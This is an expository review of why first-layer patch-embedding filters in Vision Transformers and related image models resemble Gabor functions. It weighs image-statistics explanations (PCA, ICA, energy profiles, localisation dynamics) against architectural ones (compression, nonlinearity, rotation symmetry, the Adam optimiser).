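# Gabor-like patch embedding filters in Vision Transformers and self-supervised image models

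## Patch embeddings and the filters in the first Vision Transformer

A convolutional neural network is an image model that slides small grids of weights, called filters, across a picture and records how strongly each one matches the pixels under it. The filters in the first layer act directly on pixels, so their weights can be drawn as small colour images. When people train these networks on photographs, the first-layer filters tend to look alike. Many show a few light and dark stripes at some angle, fading towards the edges, and others show blobs of colour. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) wrote in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that this happens across datasets and training goals, with or without labels, and so regularly that practitioners who see anything else suspect a bug or badly chosen settings. Their experiment tested whether the first layer can be reused,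 not how its filters look. They trained a network on half the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, then copied its first layer into a new network, kept it fixed, and trained the remaining layers on the other half, with hardly any loss of accuracy.

### The Gabor function

The striped filters resemble Gabor functions, which neuroscientists also use to model cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. A Gabor function is a wave multiplied by a bell-shaped envelope. With its parameters written out, the form that Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, use is

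$$g(x,y)=A\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{u^2}{2\sigma_u^2}-\frac{v^2}{2\sigma_v^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f u+\varphi)$$

$$u=(x-x_0)\cos\theta+(y-y_0)\sin\theta,\qquad v=-(x-x_0)\sin\theta+(y-y_0)\cos\theta$$

Here x and y are the position of a pixel, and u and v are the same position measured from the centre of the pattern, (x₀, y₀), along tilted axes. The angle θ sets the direction in which the wave rises and falls, and the stripes run at right angles to that direction. The frequency f is the number of cycles per pixel, and A is the overall strength. The phase φ shifts the stripes under the envelope. At φ = 0 a stripe sits in the middle, while a quarter turn puts a boundary between light and dark there, which makes the filter an edge detector. The widths σ_u and σ_v set how quickly the pattern fades along the wave and along the stripes.

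The envelope's widths matter most for what follows. If they are small compared with the patch, the pattern is localised, with most of its weight in a small part of the patch. If they are very large, the envelope is flat and the pattern is a plain wave across the whole patch.

### The patch embedding

The Vision Transformer, or ViT, has a first layer of a different build, and it is not obvious that the same filters should appear there. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, took the transformer, a network that had become standard for text, and gave it pieces of pictures in place of words. A transformer works on a sequence of vectors, so the picture first has to become one. The layer that does this is the patch embedding. Take ViT-L/32, the "Large" model with patches 32 pixels wide, and a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the size in training:

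1. Cut the picture into 7 × 7 = 49 square patches that do not overlap.
2. Flatten each patch. It has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes a row of 3,072 numbers.
3. Multiply the row by a learned matrix E with 3,072 rows and 1,024 columns. The result is a vector of 1,024 numbers. Every patch goes through the same matrix.
4. Add a position vector, also 1,024 learned numbers, one such vector for each of the 49 places. Without it the later layers could not tell the top left of the picture from the bottom right.

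For patch number i the result is x_i E + p_i, where x_i is the flattened patch and p_i the position vector. (The model also puts one extra learned vector at the front of the sequence. It contains no pixels and has no bearing on the filters.)

The filters are in step 3, where the layer computes output j by multiplying each of the patch's 3,072 pixel values by the matching weight in column j and adding the products. Column j therefore has one weight for each pixel value and can be rearranged into a 32 × 32 colour image, which is the filter of output j. *Vision Transformer Visualization* (2022) defines a unit in this layer the same way. ViT-L/32 has 1,024 filters, with about 3.1 million weights in total. The position vector is the same for every input image, so it shifts the outputs by a constant and does not change the filters.

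A patch embedding is a convolution whose stride, the distance the filter moves between positions, equals the filter's width. A 32 × 32 filter that moves across the image one pixel at a time computes a sum of products at each of 193 × 193 positions. If it moves 32 pixels at a time, it does the same calculation at 7 × 7 positions, which correspond to the 49 patches. *Quick ViTs* (Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues, 2025) implements the patch embedding this way. Only the size of the stride is unusual. Convolutional networks mostly use a shorter one, so that neighbouring windows overlap, whereas in a ViT each pixel falls into one window.

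Flattening a patch discards the information about which pixels are neighbours. If someone shuffled the pixels of every patch in the same fixed order before training, the layer could learn exactly as well, with the rows of its matrix shuffled to match. The matrix has no built-in bias towards smooth patterns or stripes, including stripes confined to one corner, so any such structure in the filters has to arise in training.

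The number of filters relative to the number of input pixel values also differs between models. In ViT-L/32 the layer is undercomplete, with 1,024 outputs for 3,072 inputs, so patches can vary in at least 2,048 independent directions without changing the output. Patches 16 pixels wide have only 768 inputs, so the Base model, with 768 outputs, has as many outputs as inputs, and the Large model has more. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' general description of the first layer as a projection to a lower-dimensional space therefore does not fit all their models.

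### What the published pictures show

Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe the appearance of these filters in three sentences and one panel of a figure. The panel shows "the top principal components" of the learned filters of ViT-L/32. Principal component analysis treats each of the 1,024 filters as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The first component is the direction in which the points spread out most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. Like a filter, each component consists of 3,072 numbers and can be shown as a colour picture, but the picture shows how the filters vary as a group and may not resemble any single filter.

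"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" says the components "resemble plausible basis functions" for the fine structure of a patch, meaning patterns that can be added in different proportions to roughly rebuild the patch from a few numbers. This was a judgement by eye, and the paper did not measure how well any function fits. The passage does not mention Gabor functions. The paper shows none of the 1,024 filters individually, but the caption calls the pictures "Filters", so a reader who relies on it will mistake the components for individual filters.

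*Investigating Vision Transformer representations* (Roy Gosthipaty and Paul, 2022), a tutorial for the Keras neural network library, shows individual filters. It displays a grid of the first 128 of the 768 filters in a ViT-B/16 trained with labels, first on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21k and then on the smaller ImageNet-1k. Roy Gosthipaty and Paul found "a stark similarity" between these filters and those of convolutional networks.

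This is more relevant, but it relies on visual inspection. They did not show convolutional filters for comparison or count how many of the 128 filters were striped. They also rescaled each filter separately so that its lowest weight became 0 and its highest became 1. As a result, a filter with tiny weights looks as bold as one with large weights, and zero weight appears as a different shade in each picture. The grid is still of some use for the question, because a localised filter would still show a flat surround. But they did not comment on localisation, and they too did not mention Gabor functions.

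### Why principal components cannot settle the question

Wave-like components appear almost everywhere in image data, even when no network is involved, so the orderly components in the ViT paper are not reliable evidence of Gabor-like filters.

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, and the similarity falls off with distance. Take the smallest patch that shows the effect, four pixels in a row. Let each have variance 1, and let the correlation between two pixels be 0.9 to the power of their distance. The table of correlations is then

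$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9&0.81&0.729\\0.9&1&0.9&0.81\\0.81&0.9&1&0.9\\0.729&0.81&0.9&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The principal components of such patches are the eigenvectors of C, the patterns that multiplication by C only rescales. Each pattern's scaling factor is its eigenvalue, which equals the variance of the patches along that pattern.

| Component of the patches | Eigenvalue | Share of variance | Weights on the four pixels |
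|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.53 | 88.2% | 0.49, 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 7.7% | 0.65, 0.28, −0.28, −0.65 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 2.6% | 0.51, −0.49, −0.49, 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 1.5% | 0.28, −0.65, 0.65, −0.28 |

The first component is nearly flat and represents overall brightness. The second is a ramp from light to dark, and the other two alternate faster. All four span the whole patch. No weight in the table is smaller than 0.28 in magnitude, whereas a localised filter would have weights near zero over most of the row. Four pixels leave little room for localisation, but the components of longer rows are also waves of rising frequency that run from end to end.

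This happens because the correlation between two pixels depends only on the distance between them. Multiplying a pattern by C replaces each pixel with a weighted sum over the row, with weights that depend only on distance. A wave multiplied by C keeps its frequency and changes only in strength, so it is an eigenvector. The argument fails only at the ends of the row, where neighbours are missing, which is why the first component dips slightly at both ends. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives the general result that, for grids in any number of dimensions whose statistics are the same everywhere, the components correspond to the plain waves of Fourier analysis.

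Real photographs come close to this. In *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets*, Alsallakh, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022) cropped 50,000 ImageNet pictures to their main object, shrank them to 40 × 40 pixels and computed the principal components. The first component separated bright pictures from dark ones and accounted for about 24% of the variance. The third contrasted top with bottom, the fourth orange with blue, and the fifth left with right. Later components had finer patterns. They did the same for 3.1 million patches of 11 × 11 pixels and printed the results beside the 96 first-layer filters of AlexNet, a convolutional network whose first-layer filters are that size. The colours in the two sets largely agree. They likened AlexNet's grey filters to Gabor functions, again by eye, but not the components, which they say tend to involve all pixels in order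 to capture the most variance.

Principal components do not reveal the shape of individual filters, even when they are computed from filters, as in the ViT paper, rather than from patches, as in the four-pixel example. Suppose a layer on the same four pixels has six filters, each of which compares two neighbours, with weight 1 on one pixel, −1 on the other, and 0 on the remaining two. There are six because there are three pairs of neighbours and two choices of sign. These filters are tiny edge detectors, about as localised as a filter can be. Yet their principal components are (0.27, −0.65, 0.65, −0.27), then (0.50, −0.50, −0.50, 0.50), then (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65). These are almost exactly the last three rows of the table in reverse order, and each stretches across the entire patch. A second layer whose filters are those three waves, at suitable strengths and with both signs, has the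 same components, so a picture of the components cannot be used to distinguish the two layers.

Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, point out that in data of all kinds, smooth signals or short signals at different positions give oscillating principal components, even if nothing in the data oscillates. They illustrate the wider problem with three sets of points that have the same principal components: a single round cloud, several separate clouds and the outline of a dinosaur.

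Still, the components do show which frequencies and colours the filters favour as a group, and later papers have plotted them for this purpose. *CLIPPO* (2022), which studied a model that takes in text as images, found that the model's top 30 components had more fine horizontal detail than those of comparable models, and that this detail increased with the share of pure text in training. Nordström and colleagues plotted the top 16 components for ViTs trained with and without labels and thought the two sets looked different. Both papers compared the components by eye, and neither comparison shows where in the patch an individual filter's weight is concentrated.

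Showing that a ViT has Gabor-like filters requires examining the individual filters and checking that they are localised. Bertoni and colleagues measured how well Gabor functions fit the first-layer filters of a convolutional network trained on small greyscale images. They fitted all 64 filters, each 7 × 7 pixels, and kept the 48 that fitted best. The mean correlation between filter and fit was 92.61%, but this excludes the worst quarter, and they noted that some filters had more complicated shapes. For a ViT, a high correlation would not be enough, because a plain wave that fills the whole patch also fits the Gabor formula, with a very wide envelope. One would also have to report the fitted widths σ_u and σ_v and compare them with the 16 or 32 pixels of the patch. Some authors have accepted less evidence. For example, *Patches Are All You Need?* (2022) prints all the patch-embedding filters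 of a convolutional model and calls them Gabor-like without fitting Gabor functions to them.

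## The view that image statistics produce the filters

One explanation for Gabor-like filters is that they come from regularities shared by nearly all photographs. If so, many learning methods should produce them, with or without labels. The oldest evidence comes from methods much simpler than deep networks.

### Sparse coding and independent component analysis

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field obtained localised patterns from photographs without labels or a deep network. Their method, sparse coding, rebuilds each patch x as a sum of learned patterns b_j, with strengths a_j that it chooses afresh for every patch. Over all the patches, it looks for the patterns and strengths that minimise

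$$\Big\|x-\sum_j a_j b_j\Big\|^2+\beta\sum_j S(a_j)$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt patch. The second, weighted by β, penalizes strengths other than zero (S can be the absolute value). Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) recount in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* that this sparseness penalty was enough to produce patterns like those that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to.

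The penalty favours localised patterns because fewer of them are needed to rebuild a local detail. If a patch is plain except for an edge in one corner, a few short stripes in that corner can rebuild it. Waves that span the patch can do so too, but many are needed to cancel out everywhere else, and each one adds to the penalty.

Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski reached a similar result in 1997 with independent component analysis, or ICA, which looks for filters whose responses are as independent of one another as possible. A common version has two steps:

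1. Whiten the patches, which means rescaling them so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
2. Find the direction w in which the responses s = w·x look least like a Gaussian, or bell-curve, distribution.

A standard measure for step 2 is excess kurtosis, which for a response s is the average of s⁴ divided by the square of the average of s², minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian, positive for a response that is usually near zero but occasionally large, and −2 for a response that is always +1 or −1. Principal component analysis can't distinguish between directions after step 1 because they all have the same variance. ICA uses structure that correlations between pairs of pixels don't capture, such as sharp edges.

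Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, ran ICA on 100,000 ImageNet patches of 64 × 64 pixels. The filters looked like those in AlexNet's first layer, while the principal components of the same patches were waves across the whole patch. They also measured the excess kurtosis of first-layer responses in three convolutional networks during training. It was near zero at the start, rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and then levelled off. AlexNet's Gabor-like filters formed during the rise. This fits the idea that the networks pick up the same structure as ICA, but it doesn't establish the cause. An edge detector has high-kurtosis responses to photographs however it formed, so the rise may only reflect the filters forming.

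The analogy is also incomplete because sparse coding and ICA explicitly optimize for sparse or independent responses, whereas a classifier is trained only to predict labels.

### What the labels contribute

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, tested whether the labels matter to the first layer at all. They compared networks by their energy profiles. Let u_i be the principal components of the image patches (not of the filters), and w_1 to w_K the filters. The profile is the list of values e_i given by

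$$e_i^2=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w_k^{\top}u_i)^2$$

Each value in the profile measures how strongly the filters as a group respond to one component. Because the components of photographic patches are roughly waves of rising frequency, the profile is close to a graph of sensitivity against frequency. Untrained filters have a nearly flat profile. The trained filters were most sensitive to intermediate frequencies and much less sensitive to very low and very high ones.

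Chowers and Weiss then computed the correlation between the profiles of different networks. Most comparisons involved VGG11, a convolutional network with filters 3 pixels wide. They trained it on small photographs in 10 or 100 categories (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and on faces (CelebA).

| Training images | VGG11 from different random starts | VGG11 and ResNet18, another convolutional network | VGG11 with true and with random labels |
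|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| CelebA | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

By contrast, the average correlation between trained and untrained layers was between −0.18 and −0.04.

The last column is the most surprising because the profile hardly changed when the labels were random. Random labels define no real categories for filters to help recognise, so the network can only memorise which label goes with which picture.

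In another test they froze the first layer of VGG networks at its random starting weights and trained the other layers on CIFAR-10. In the deep versions, this made almost no difference to training or test accuracy. So the networks learn the profile consistently even though the task does not require it.

This second result probably depends on the size of the layer. VGG11's first layer turns 27 numbers (3 × 3 pixels in three colours) into 64, so random filters almost certainly keep all the information in a patch, and later layers can make up for poorly chosen filters. The undercomplete layer of ViT-L/32 cannot keep all the information, so bad filters could do more harm there.

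### A formula for the energy profile

If the task does not determine the profile, the images and the training method might. Chowers and Weiss worked this out for a linear network, in which the output is simply the filters' responses averaged over the image. After t training steps of size η, their result simplifies to

$$e_i=\frac{\tilde c}{\lambda_i}\,\Big|1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t\Big|+\xi_i$$

Here λ_i² is the variance of the patches along component i, in other words the eigenvalue. The constant c̃ is the same for all components, and ξ_i is a remnant of the random starting weights that vanishes as those weights shrink. The derivation makes several assumptions:

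- The network learns by gradient descent on squared error, from random filters with mean zero.
- Different patches of one image are uncorrelated with each other.
- The labels are uncorrelated with each individual component of the patches.
- The number of patches goes to infinity.

A network can learn filters from labels that have no real relation to its input, because any finite dataset contains accidental correlations between the two. Gradient descent builds the filters from these correlations, which tend to be larger for components along which patches vary more.

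The four-pixel patches from earlier, with eigenvalues 3.53, 0.31, 0.10 and 0.06, show how the profile develops. With a step size of 0.2 and without the constant factor and the remnant, the formula gives:

| Component of the patches | After 1 step | After 20 steps | After 100 steps | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearly flat) | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.30 | 1.79 | 1.80 |
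| 3 | 0.06 | 1.06 | 2.73 | 3.13 |
| 4 (fastest) | 0.05 | 0.88 | 2.86 | 4.04 |

After one step the filters respond mostly to overall brightness, where the patches vary most. After 20 steps the response to brightness has stopped growing while the others are still growing, so the peak is at an intermediate frequency, as in real networks. In the limit each value is 1/λ_i, where λ_i is the standard deviation of the patches along component i. The responses to all components then have the same spread, which is called whitening. After 20 steps the spreads are 1.00, 0.72, 0.34 and 0.22, so the whitening is only partial. On this account the peak is at an intermediate frequency because training stops early, not because those frequencies are the most useful.

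Chowers and Weiss compared the formula with real, nonlinear networks, choosing the t that gave the best fit. The correlations were 0.90 for ImageNet (averaged over five models), 0.94 for CIFAR-10 and 0.96 for CelebA, compared with 0.1 for an untrained layer. Because they fitted t, this confirms the shape of the profile but not how long it takes to appear. They also measured the whitening directly. In raw images, the correlation between positions 10 pixels apart was above 0.5. Random filters left it almost unchanged, while learned filters reduced it to about 0.2.

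Their most convincing evidence comes from changing the data. They sorted the CIFAR-10 images by their energy along one principal component, divided them into ten equal groups, and used the groups as labels. This broke the assumption that labels and components are uncorrelated. In the example they highlight, the correlation between the profile for these labels and the profile for random labels fell to around 0. In a separate experiment, they kept the labels and multiplied one component of every patch by a constant. The profile changed, and the formula still matched it after they updated the eigenvalue.

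The derivation is less secure than the fit. Patches of the same photograph are correlated, as the paper's own measurement at 10 pixels suggests. The proof also assumes that the accidental correlations converge to their typical size as data accumulates, but their scatter shrinks only as fast as that size, so the profile for a single set of labels would stay noisy. In the linear network, every filter receives the same update and learns the same pattern, so the formula can't explain why a real first layer has filters with many different orientations and positions.

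It is also unclear how far the result extends to ViTs. All the networks in the 2022 paper are convolutional, and none is self-supervised, meaning trained on a task made from the images themselves. ViTs are usually trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. The formula assumes that the components develop independently, and with Adam they no longer do.

### Frequency does not determine location

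Even an exact match between two energy profiles would not show that the filters look alike. In the four-pixel example, at least two sets of filters whiten the patches. One consists of the four waves, multiplied by the values in the last column of the table above. The other has one filter centred on each pixel, and the filter for the second pixel has weights −1.05, 2.73, −0.96 and −0.24. The two sets have identical energy profiles, but the waves span the row, while each filter in the other set has most of its weight on one pixel and its neighbours. Correlations between pairs of pixels do not determine which set to use. ICA selects the filters in its second step, using the non-Gaussian structure left after whitening.

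In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) extended this line of theory to contrastive training and found much the same limit. In contrastive training, a network learns to give similar outputs for two altered versions of one image and different outputs for different images. They studied convolutional networks with one hidden layer and simple alterations, such as shifts, blur and changes of contrast. They proved that, for images whose statistics are the same everywhere, plain waves are the best filters and the network partially whitens its input. In their experiments, the networks learned plain waves from both photographs and synthetic noise.

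But when they used the stronger alterations common in practice, including crops of random size and shape, the filters became "much more localized", judging by eye. The researchers suggest that localised filters respond more consistently to the two versions of an image. This counts against the strongest form of the image-statistics view, because the photographs were the same and only the task had changed.

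### How localised filters can arise

Ingrosso and Goldt investigated which property of images makes filters localised. Their network had a fully connected first layer, which, like a patch embedding, has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. They made 28 × 28 pixel images by passing smooth Gaussian noise through a function that pushed most pixels towards one of two values, which created sharp edges. The network had to tell apart two classes of images whose pixels were correlated over different distances.

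To measure localisation, they used the inverse participation ratio:

$$\mathrm{IPR}(w)=\frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if all the weight is on one pixel, and 1/784, or about 0.001, if the weight is spread evenly over a 28 × 28 image. About half of the 100 filters became localised and had a high ratio, while the others became combinations of waves. The same network trained on Gaussian images with exactly the same correlations between pixels was almost as accurate, but none of its filters became localised.

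This is strong evidence because the two sets of images differed only in their non-Gaussian structure. A simplified model with a single neuron helps explain the result. One part of the weight update multiplies the weights by the table of pixel correlations, which turns a wave into another wave, as in the four-pixel example. The other part depends on a statistic computed from four pixels at a time, which is exactly zero for Gaussian images. When Ingrosso and Goldt removed that part, the localisation disappeared.

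Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, derived a more detailed mechanism. For one neuron early in training, they found

$$\frac{2}{\tau}\frac{dw}{dt}=h\!\left(\frac{\Sigma_1 w}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma_1 w}}\right)-(\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)\,w$$

where Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the tables of pixel correlations for the two classes and τ sets the speed of learning. The function h acts on each pixel separately. If the pixel values have variance 1 and excess kurtosis k, it is approximately

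$$h(z)\approx\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\left(z-\frac{k}{6}z^3\right)$$

For Gaussian pixels, k is 0 and h is a straight line, so no part of the filter grows faster than the rest. If every pixel is +1 or −1, k is −2 and the bracket becomes z + z³/3. For a pixel with z = 0.6, this is 12% above the straight line, while for one with z = 0.2 it is about 1% above. Any spot that starts slightly stronger therefore grows faster, and its neighbours grow with it because the input to h is a smoothed version of the weights. The last term of the equation limits the filter's overall size, and the filter ends up as a single bump.

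Positive kurtosis reverses the boost, and the filter stays spread out. In simulations with 30 random starts per setting, the inverse participation ratio was close to 1 when k was clearly negative and close to 0 when k was positive. The equation also predicted where the bump would form in 26 of 28 runs.

Training on non-Gaussian images is therefore not enough to produce localised filters. Lufkin and colleagues proved that one broad family of distributions, many of them strongly non-Gaussian, leads this neuron to learn plain waves. ICA, by contrast, found localised filters in data with an excess kurtosis of 7.66, where their analysis predicts that a trained neuron would not. So ICA's success on photographs does not guarantee that a network will find the same filters for the same reason.

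Neither study trained a network on photographs. The filters Lufkin and colleagues obtained were also simple bumps with no preferred orientation, so they had the envelope of a Gabor function but not its stripes. The mechanism explains localisation in idealised images but does not yet explain Gabor-like filters.

### A Vision Transformer trained on fractals

If image statistics produce the filters, artificial images with the right statistics should be able to replace photographs. Nakashima, Kataoka and colleagues (2021) did something close to this in *Can Vision Transformers Learn without Natural Images?* They trained a ViT on a million computer-generated fractals, shapes whose parts repeat the pattern of the whole. The model had to predict which of 1,000 sets of parameters had produced each image, so the training needed no human labels.

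The paper describes the filters inconsistently. The results section calls them "similar" to those of a ViT trained on ImageNet, but spread over a wider area, whereas the ImageNet filters seem concentrated near the centre. The figure caption calls them "slightly different", and the conclusion calls them "different". These judgements were all made by eye. The paper also displays the filters the way Dosovitskiy and colleagues did, but does not make clear whether the pictures show individual filters or principal components. If they show components, a wider spread would not show that any single filter is less localised.

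Either result of the fractal experiment would fit the image-statistics view, so the experiment is only a weak test. If fractals and photographs really do produce similar filters, then photographs are not required, but the view can explain this because fractals also have sharp edges and detail at many scales. If the filters differ, then the training images affect their form, as the view predicts. A stronger test would measure the correlations and non-Gaussian structure of the fractals, predict how the filters should change, and then check individual filters for localisation. A test modelled on Ingrosso and Goldt's Gaussian control could use artificial images that match the correlations of photographs but have no edges.

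The same group later found that edges strongly affect accuracy. In *Replacing Labeled Real-image Datasets with Auto-generated Contours*, Kataoka, Hayamizu and colleagues (2022) pre-trained ViTs on images of nested polygon outlines, then continued training on ImageNet-1k. The Base model reached 82.4%, compared with 81.8% after pre-training on ImageNet-21k photographs. In a smaller experiment, they broke up the outlines with lines in the background colour, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.5% to 46.2%. Pre-training evidently can work well without photographs, though it seems to require intact contours. Accuracy alone can't show whether the broken outlines also changed the patch-embedding filters.

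## The view that architecture decides whether the filters look like Gabors

*MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) shows two networks that learned dissimilar first-layer filters from the same photographs, which suggests that the photographs alone do not determine the filters. MLP-Mixer has the same patch embedding as a ViT, but it replaces the attention that follows with two kinds of small network. One kind combines the values of a single output unit of the embedding across all patches, and the other combines all the units of a single patch.

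### MLP-Mixer and ConvMixer

Tolstikhin and colleagues pre-trained their models on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 300 million labelled images, and showed the embedding filters of two. Mixer-B/32 had orderly low-frequency filters, which they call Gabor-like. Most filters of Mixer-B/16 had high frequencies and no clear structure. They report the same difference between patch sizes 32 and 16 at every model size. They judged the filters by eye and did not fit Gabor functions or measure localisation.

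Even so, the difference is hard to explain by image statistics. The two models had the same images, labels and number of output units, and 16-pixel patches are just smaller crops of the same photographs. Mixer-B/16 also trained successfully. After fine-tuning, it classified 80.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 75.5% for Mixer-B/32.

Trockman and Kolter (2022), in *Patches Are All You Need?*, got a different result with ConvMixer, which follows the patch embedding with ordinary convolutions. They showed Gabor-like filters from two models, one with 14-pixel patches and one with 7-pixel patches. Both models also had blobs of colour, and the 7-pixel filters looked like smaller copies of the 14-pixel ones. Some filters looked like noise, which they thought might mean the models needed more regularisation, longer training or more data. They warned against reading much into the pictures.

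So small patches do not by themselves prevent structure. The table compares the sizes of the layers. (The caption of the 14-pixel picture gives the model 1,024 units and the text gives it 1,536. Trockman and Kolter trained models of both widths, so either could be right.)

| Model | Input values | Output units | Filters, judged by eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer-S/32 | 3,072 | 512 | Gabor-like, low frequency |
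| Mixer-B/32 | 3,072 | 768 | Gabor-like, low frequency |
| Mixer-S/16 | 768 | 512 | No such structure |
| Mixer-B/16 | 768 | 768 | Mostly high frequency, no clear structure |
| ConvMixer, 14-pixel patches | 588 | 1,024 or 1,536 | Gabor-like, colour blobs, some noise |
| ConvMixer, 7-pixel patches | 147 | 768 | Gabor-like, colour blobs, some noise |

The Mixer and ConvMixer rows also differ in training. ConvMixer was trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet-1k with heavy data augmentation, while the JFT-300M models were trained with only cropping and flipping. Tolstikhin and colleagues noticed that heavy augmentation strongly changed the weights of Mixer's later layers, and it could also change those of the first layer.

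Neither paper tested why the filters differ. The next two explanations are inferences from how the models are built.

### Compression

Mixer-B/32's patch embedding reduces 3,072 values to 768, so it must discard some information. Removing fine detail loses the least, because photographs vary least at that scale, and what remains is smooth. Mixer-B/16 maps 768 values to 768, so it can keep all the information and its filters don't have to be smooth.

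Mixer-S/16 doesn't fit the explanation that compression produces structured filters, because it compresses 768 values into 512 and its filters still have no visible structure. The degree of compression may still matter, since Mixer-S/16 can keep two thirds of the directions in which patches vary, which leaves room for a lot of fine detail, while Mixer-B/32 can keep only a quarter. But compression can't be the full explanation, because ConvMixer's layers are overcomplete, with up to five times as many outputs as inputs, and their filters are also structured.

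Compression also doesn't determine whether filters are localized. Suppose a layer on the four-pixel patches from earlier has only two outputs and keeps the two components with the most variance. Its filters could be the components themselves, which extend across the whole patch. They could also be the sum and difference of the components, rescaled to unit length: (0.81, 0.56, 0.16, −0.11) and (−0.11, 0.16, 0.56, 0.81), the second with its sign flipped. These filters are each weighted towards one end of the row, but the layer discards the same information with either pair.

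A filter that looks like noise may still respond mainly to a few principal components of the image patches. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that eight of the 768 principal components of 16 × 16 ImageNet patches account for 90% of their variance. A filter with equal squared weight on all 768 components looks like noise because about 99% of its squared weight lies outside those eight, yet 90% of the variance in its response comes from them. The other components vary so little that their weights hardly affect the output, so training puts little pressure on those weights to become orderly. Some of the disorder in Mixer-B/16's filters could be harmless in this way, and an energy profile weighted by each component's variance would show how much.

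### The nonlinearity after the first layer

Convolutional networks and ConvMixer apply a nonlinearity to each unit straight after the first layer, for example by replacing negative responses with zero. A ViT has no nonlinearity at that point, and its later layers use the embedding only through learned matrices. These matrices can mix the units in any way, so the individual filters are undetermined.

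To see why, let W be the matrix whose rows are the filters, and let p be the position vector. A patch x then becomes z = Wx + p.

1. Before using z, a ViT applies layer normalisation. It subtracts the mean m of the entries of z and divides by their standard deviation s, which gives N(z) = (z − m**1**)/s, where **1** is the vector of ones. (A learned scale and offset follow, but the next matrix can absorb them.)
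2. Let Q be a rotation, so QᵀQ = I, that also keeps the all-ones vector fixed, so Q**1** = **1**. It changes neither the length of z nor the mean of its entries. Therefore N(Qz) = QN(z).
3. Each later layer adds to z a term of the form B g(A N(z)). The matrix A reads from z, B writes back to it, and g is everything in between. Now replace W with QW, p with Qp, A with AQᵀ and B with QB. The new term is

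$$QB\,g\big(AQ^{\top}N(Qz)\big)=QB\,g\big(AQ^{\top}Q\,N(z)\big)=Q\,\big[B\,g(A\,N(z))\big]$$

4. Every intermediate vector is now Q times its old value. The final matrix also reads through N, so it can remove Q in the same way, and the model gives the same output for every image.

Each row of QW is a mixture of all the old filters, so the new filters can look completely different. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied such a rotation to a trained 200-million-parameter language model, using a simpler normalisation that allows any rotation, and the model's loss hardly changed.

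A ViT could compute the same function with either of the two sets of whitening filters for four-pixel patches, one of waves and one of localised filters, if the negative of every filter were added to each set. Each set would then average to zero, and both would have the same WᵀW, so some Q of the required kind would turn one into the other.

The rotation does preserve some things:

$$(QW)^{\top}(QW)=W^{\top}Q^{\top}QW=W^{\top}W$$

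The eigenvectors of WᵀW are the uncentred principal components of the filters, computed without subtracting the average filter. They stay the same, and so does the energy profile that Chowers and Weiss used, because the sum of squared responses to a component u is uᵀWᵀWu. Adding the same picture to every filter also leaves the function unchanged, because it shifts all the entries of z equally and layer normalisation subtracts the shift, but it does change WᵀW. Components computed after subtracting the average filter are unaffected by either change, so they are safer to report for a ViT. This is a point in favour of the original ViT paper's decision to show components.

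The argument fails if each unit applies a nonlinearity σ, because σ(QWx) generally differs from Qσ(Wx) and no later matrix can correct the difference. The form of each filter then matters, which could explain why convolutional networks and ConvMixer have individually recognizable filters.

This view does not explain MLP-Mixer's filters. No nonlinearity directly follows Mixer's embedding, but the first small network that combines patches applies one to the values of a single unit at a time, before the units have mixed. Later layers therefore cannot undo a rotation Q of the filters, so the individual filters matter in Mixer too. Yet the filters of Mixer-B/16 have no clear structure, while those of Mixer-B/32, which is built the same way, do. Conversely, ViT-B/16's filters are free to rotate, yet those that Roy Gosthipaty and Paul displayed looked to them like convolutional filters. If these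 judgements by eye hold up, a nonlinearity on each unit is neither sufficient nor necessary for Gabor-like filters.

### What the optimiser adds

The ViT result is hard to reconcile with the rotation argument. A ViT's random starting weights favour no particular mixture of units. Under plain gradient descent, rotating the starting weights rotates the weights at every later step in the same way, so the trained filters should be no more localised than a random mixture of themselves. If they are more localised, something in the training must treat the units separately.

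Adam is the obvious candidate, because each weight's step size depends on that weight's own past gradients. Elhage and colleagues tested whether their language model favoured particular units. If it didn't, the values across units for a given word should have an excess kurtosis of about 0. The measured excess kurtosis was much higher, and a random rotation reduced it to about 0. It stayed high when the researchers replaced layer normalisation with a version that treats all units alike, and experiments with rotations during training made rounding errors an unlikely cause, so they provisionally attributed the effect to Adam.

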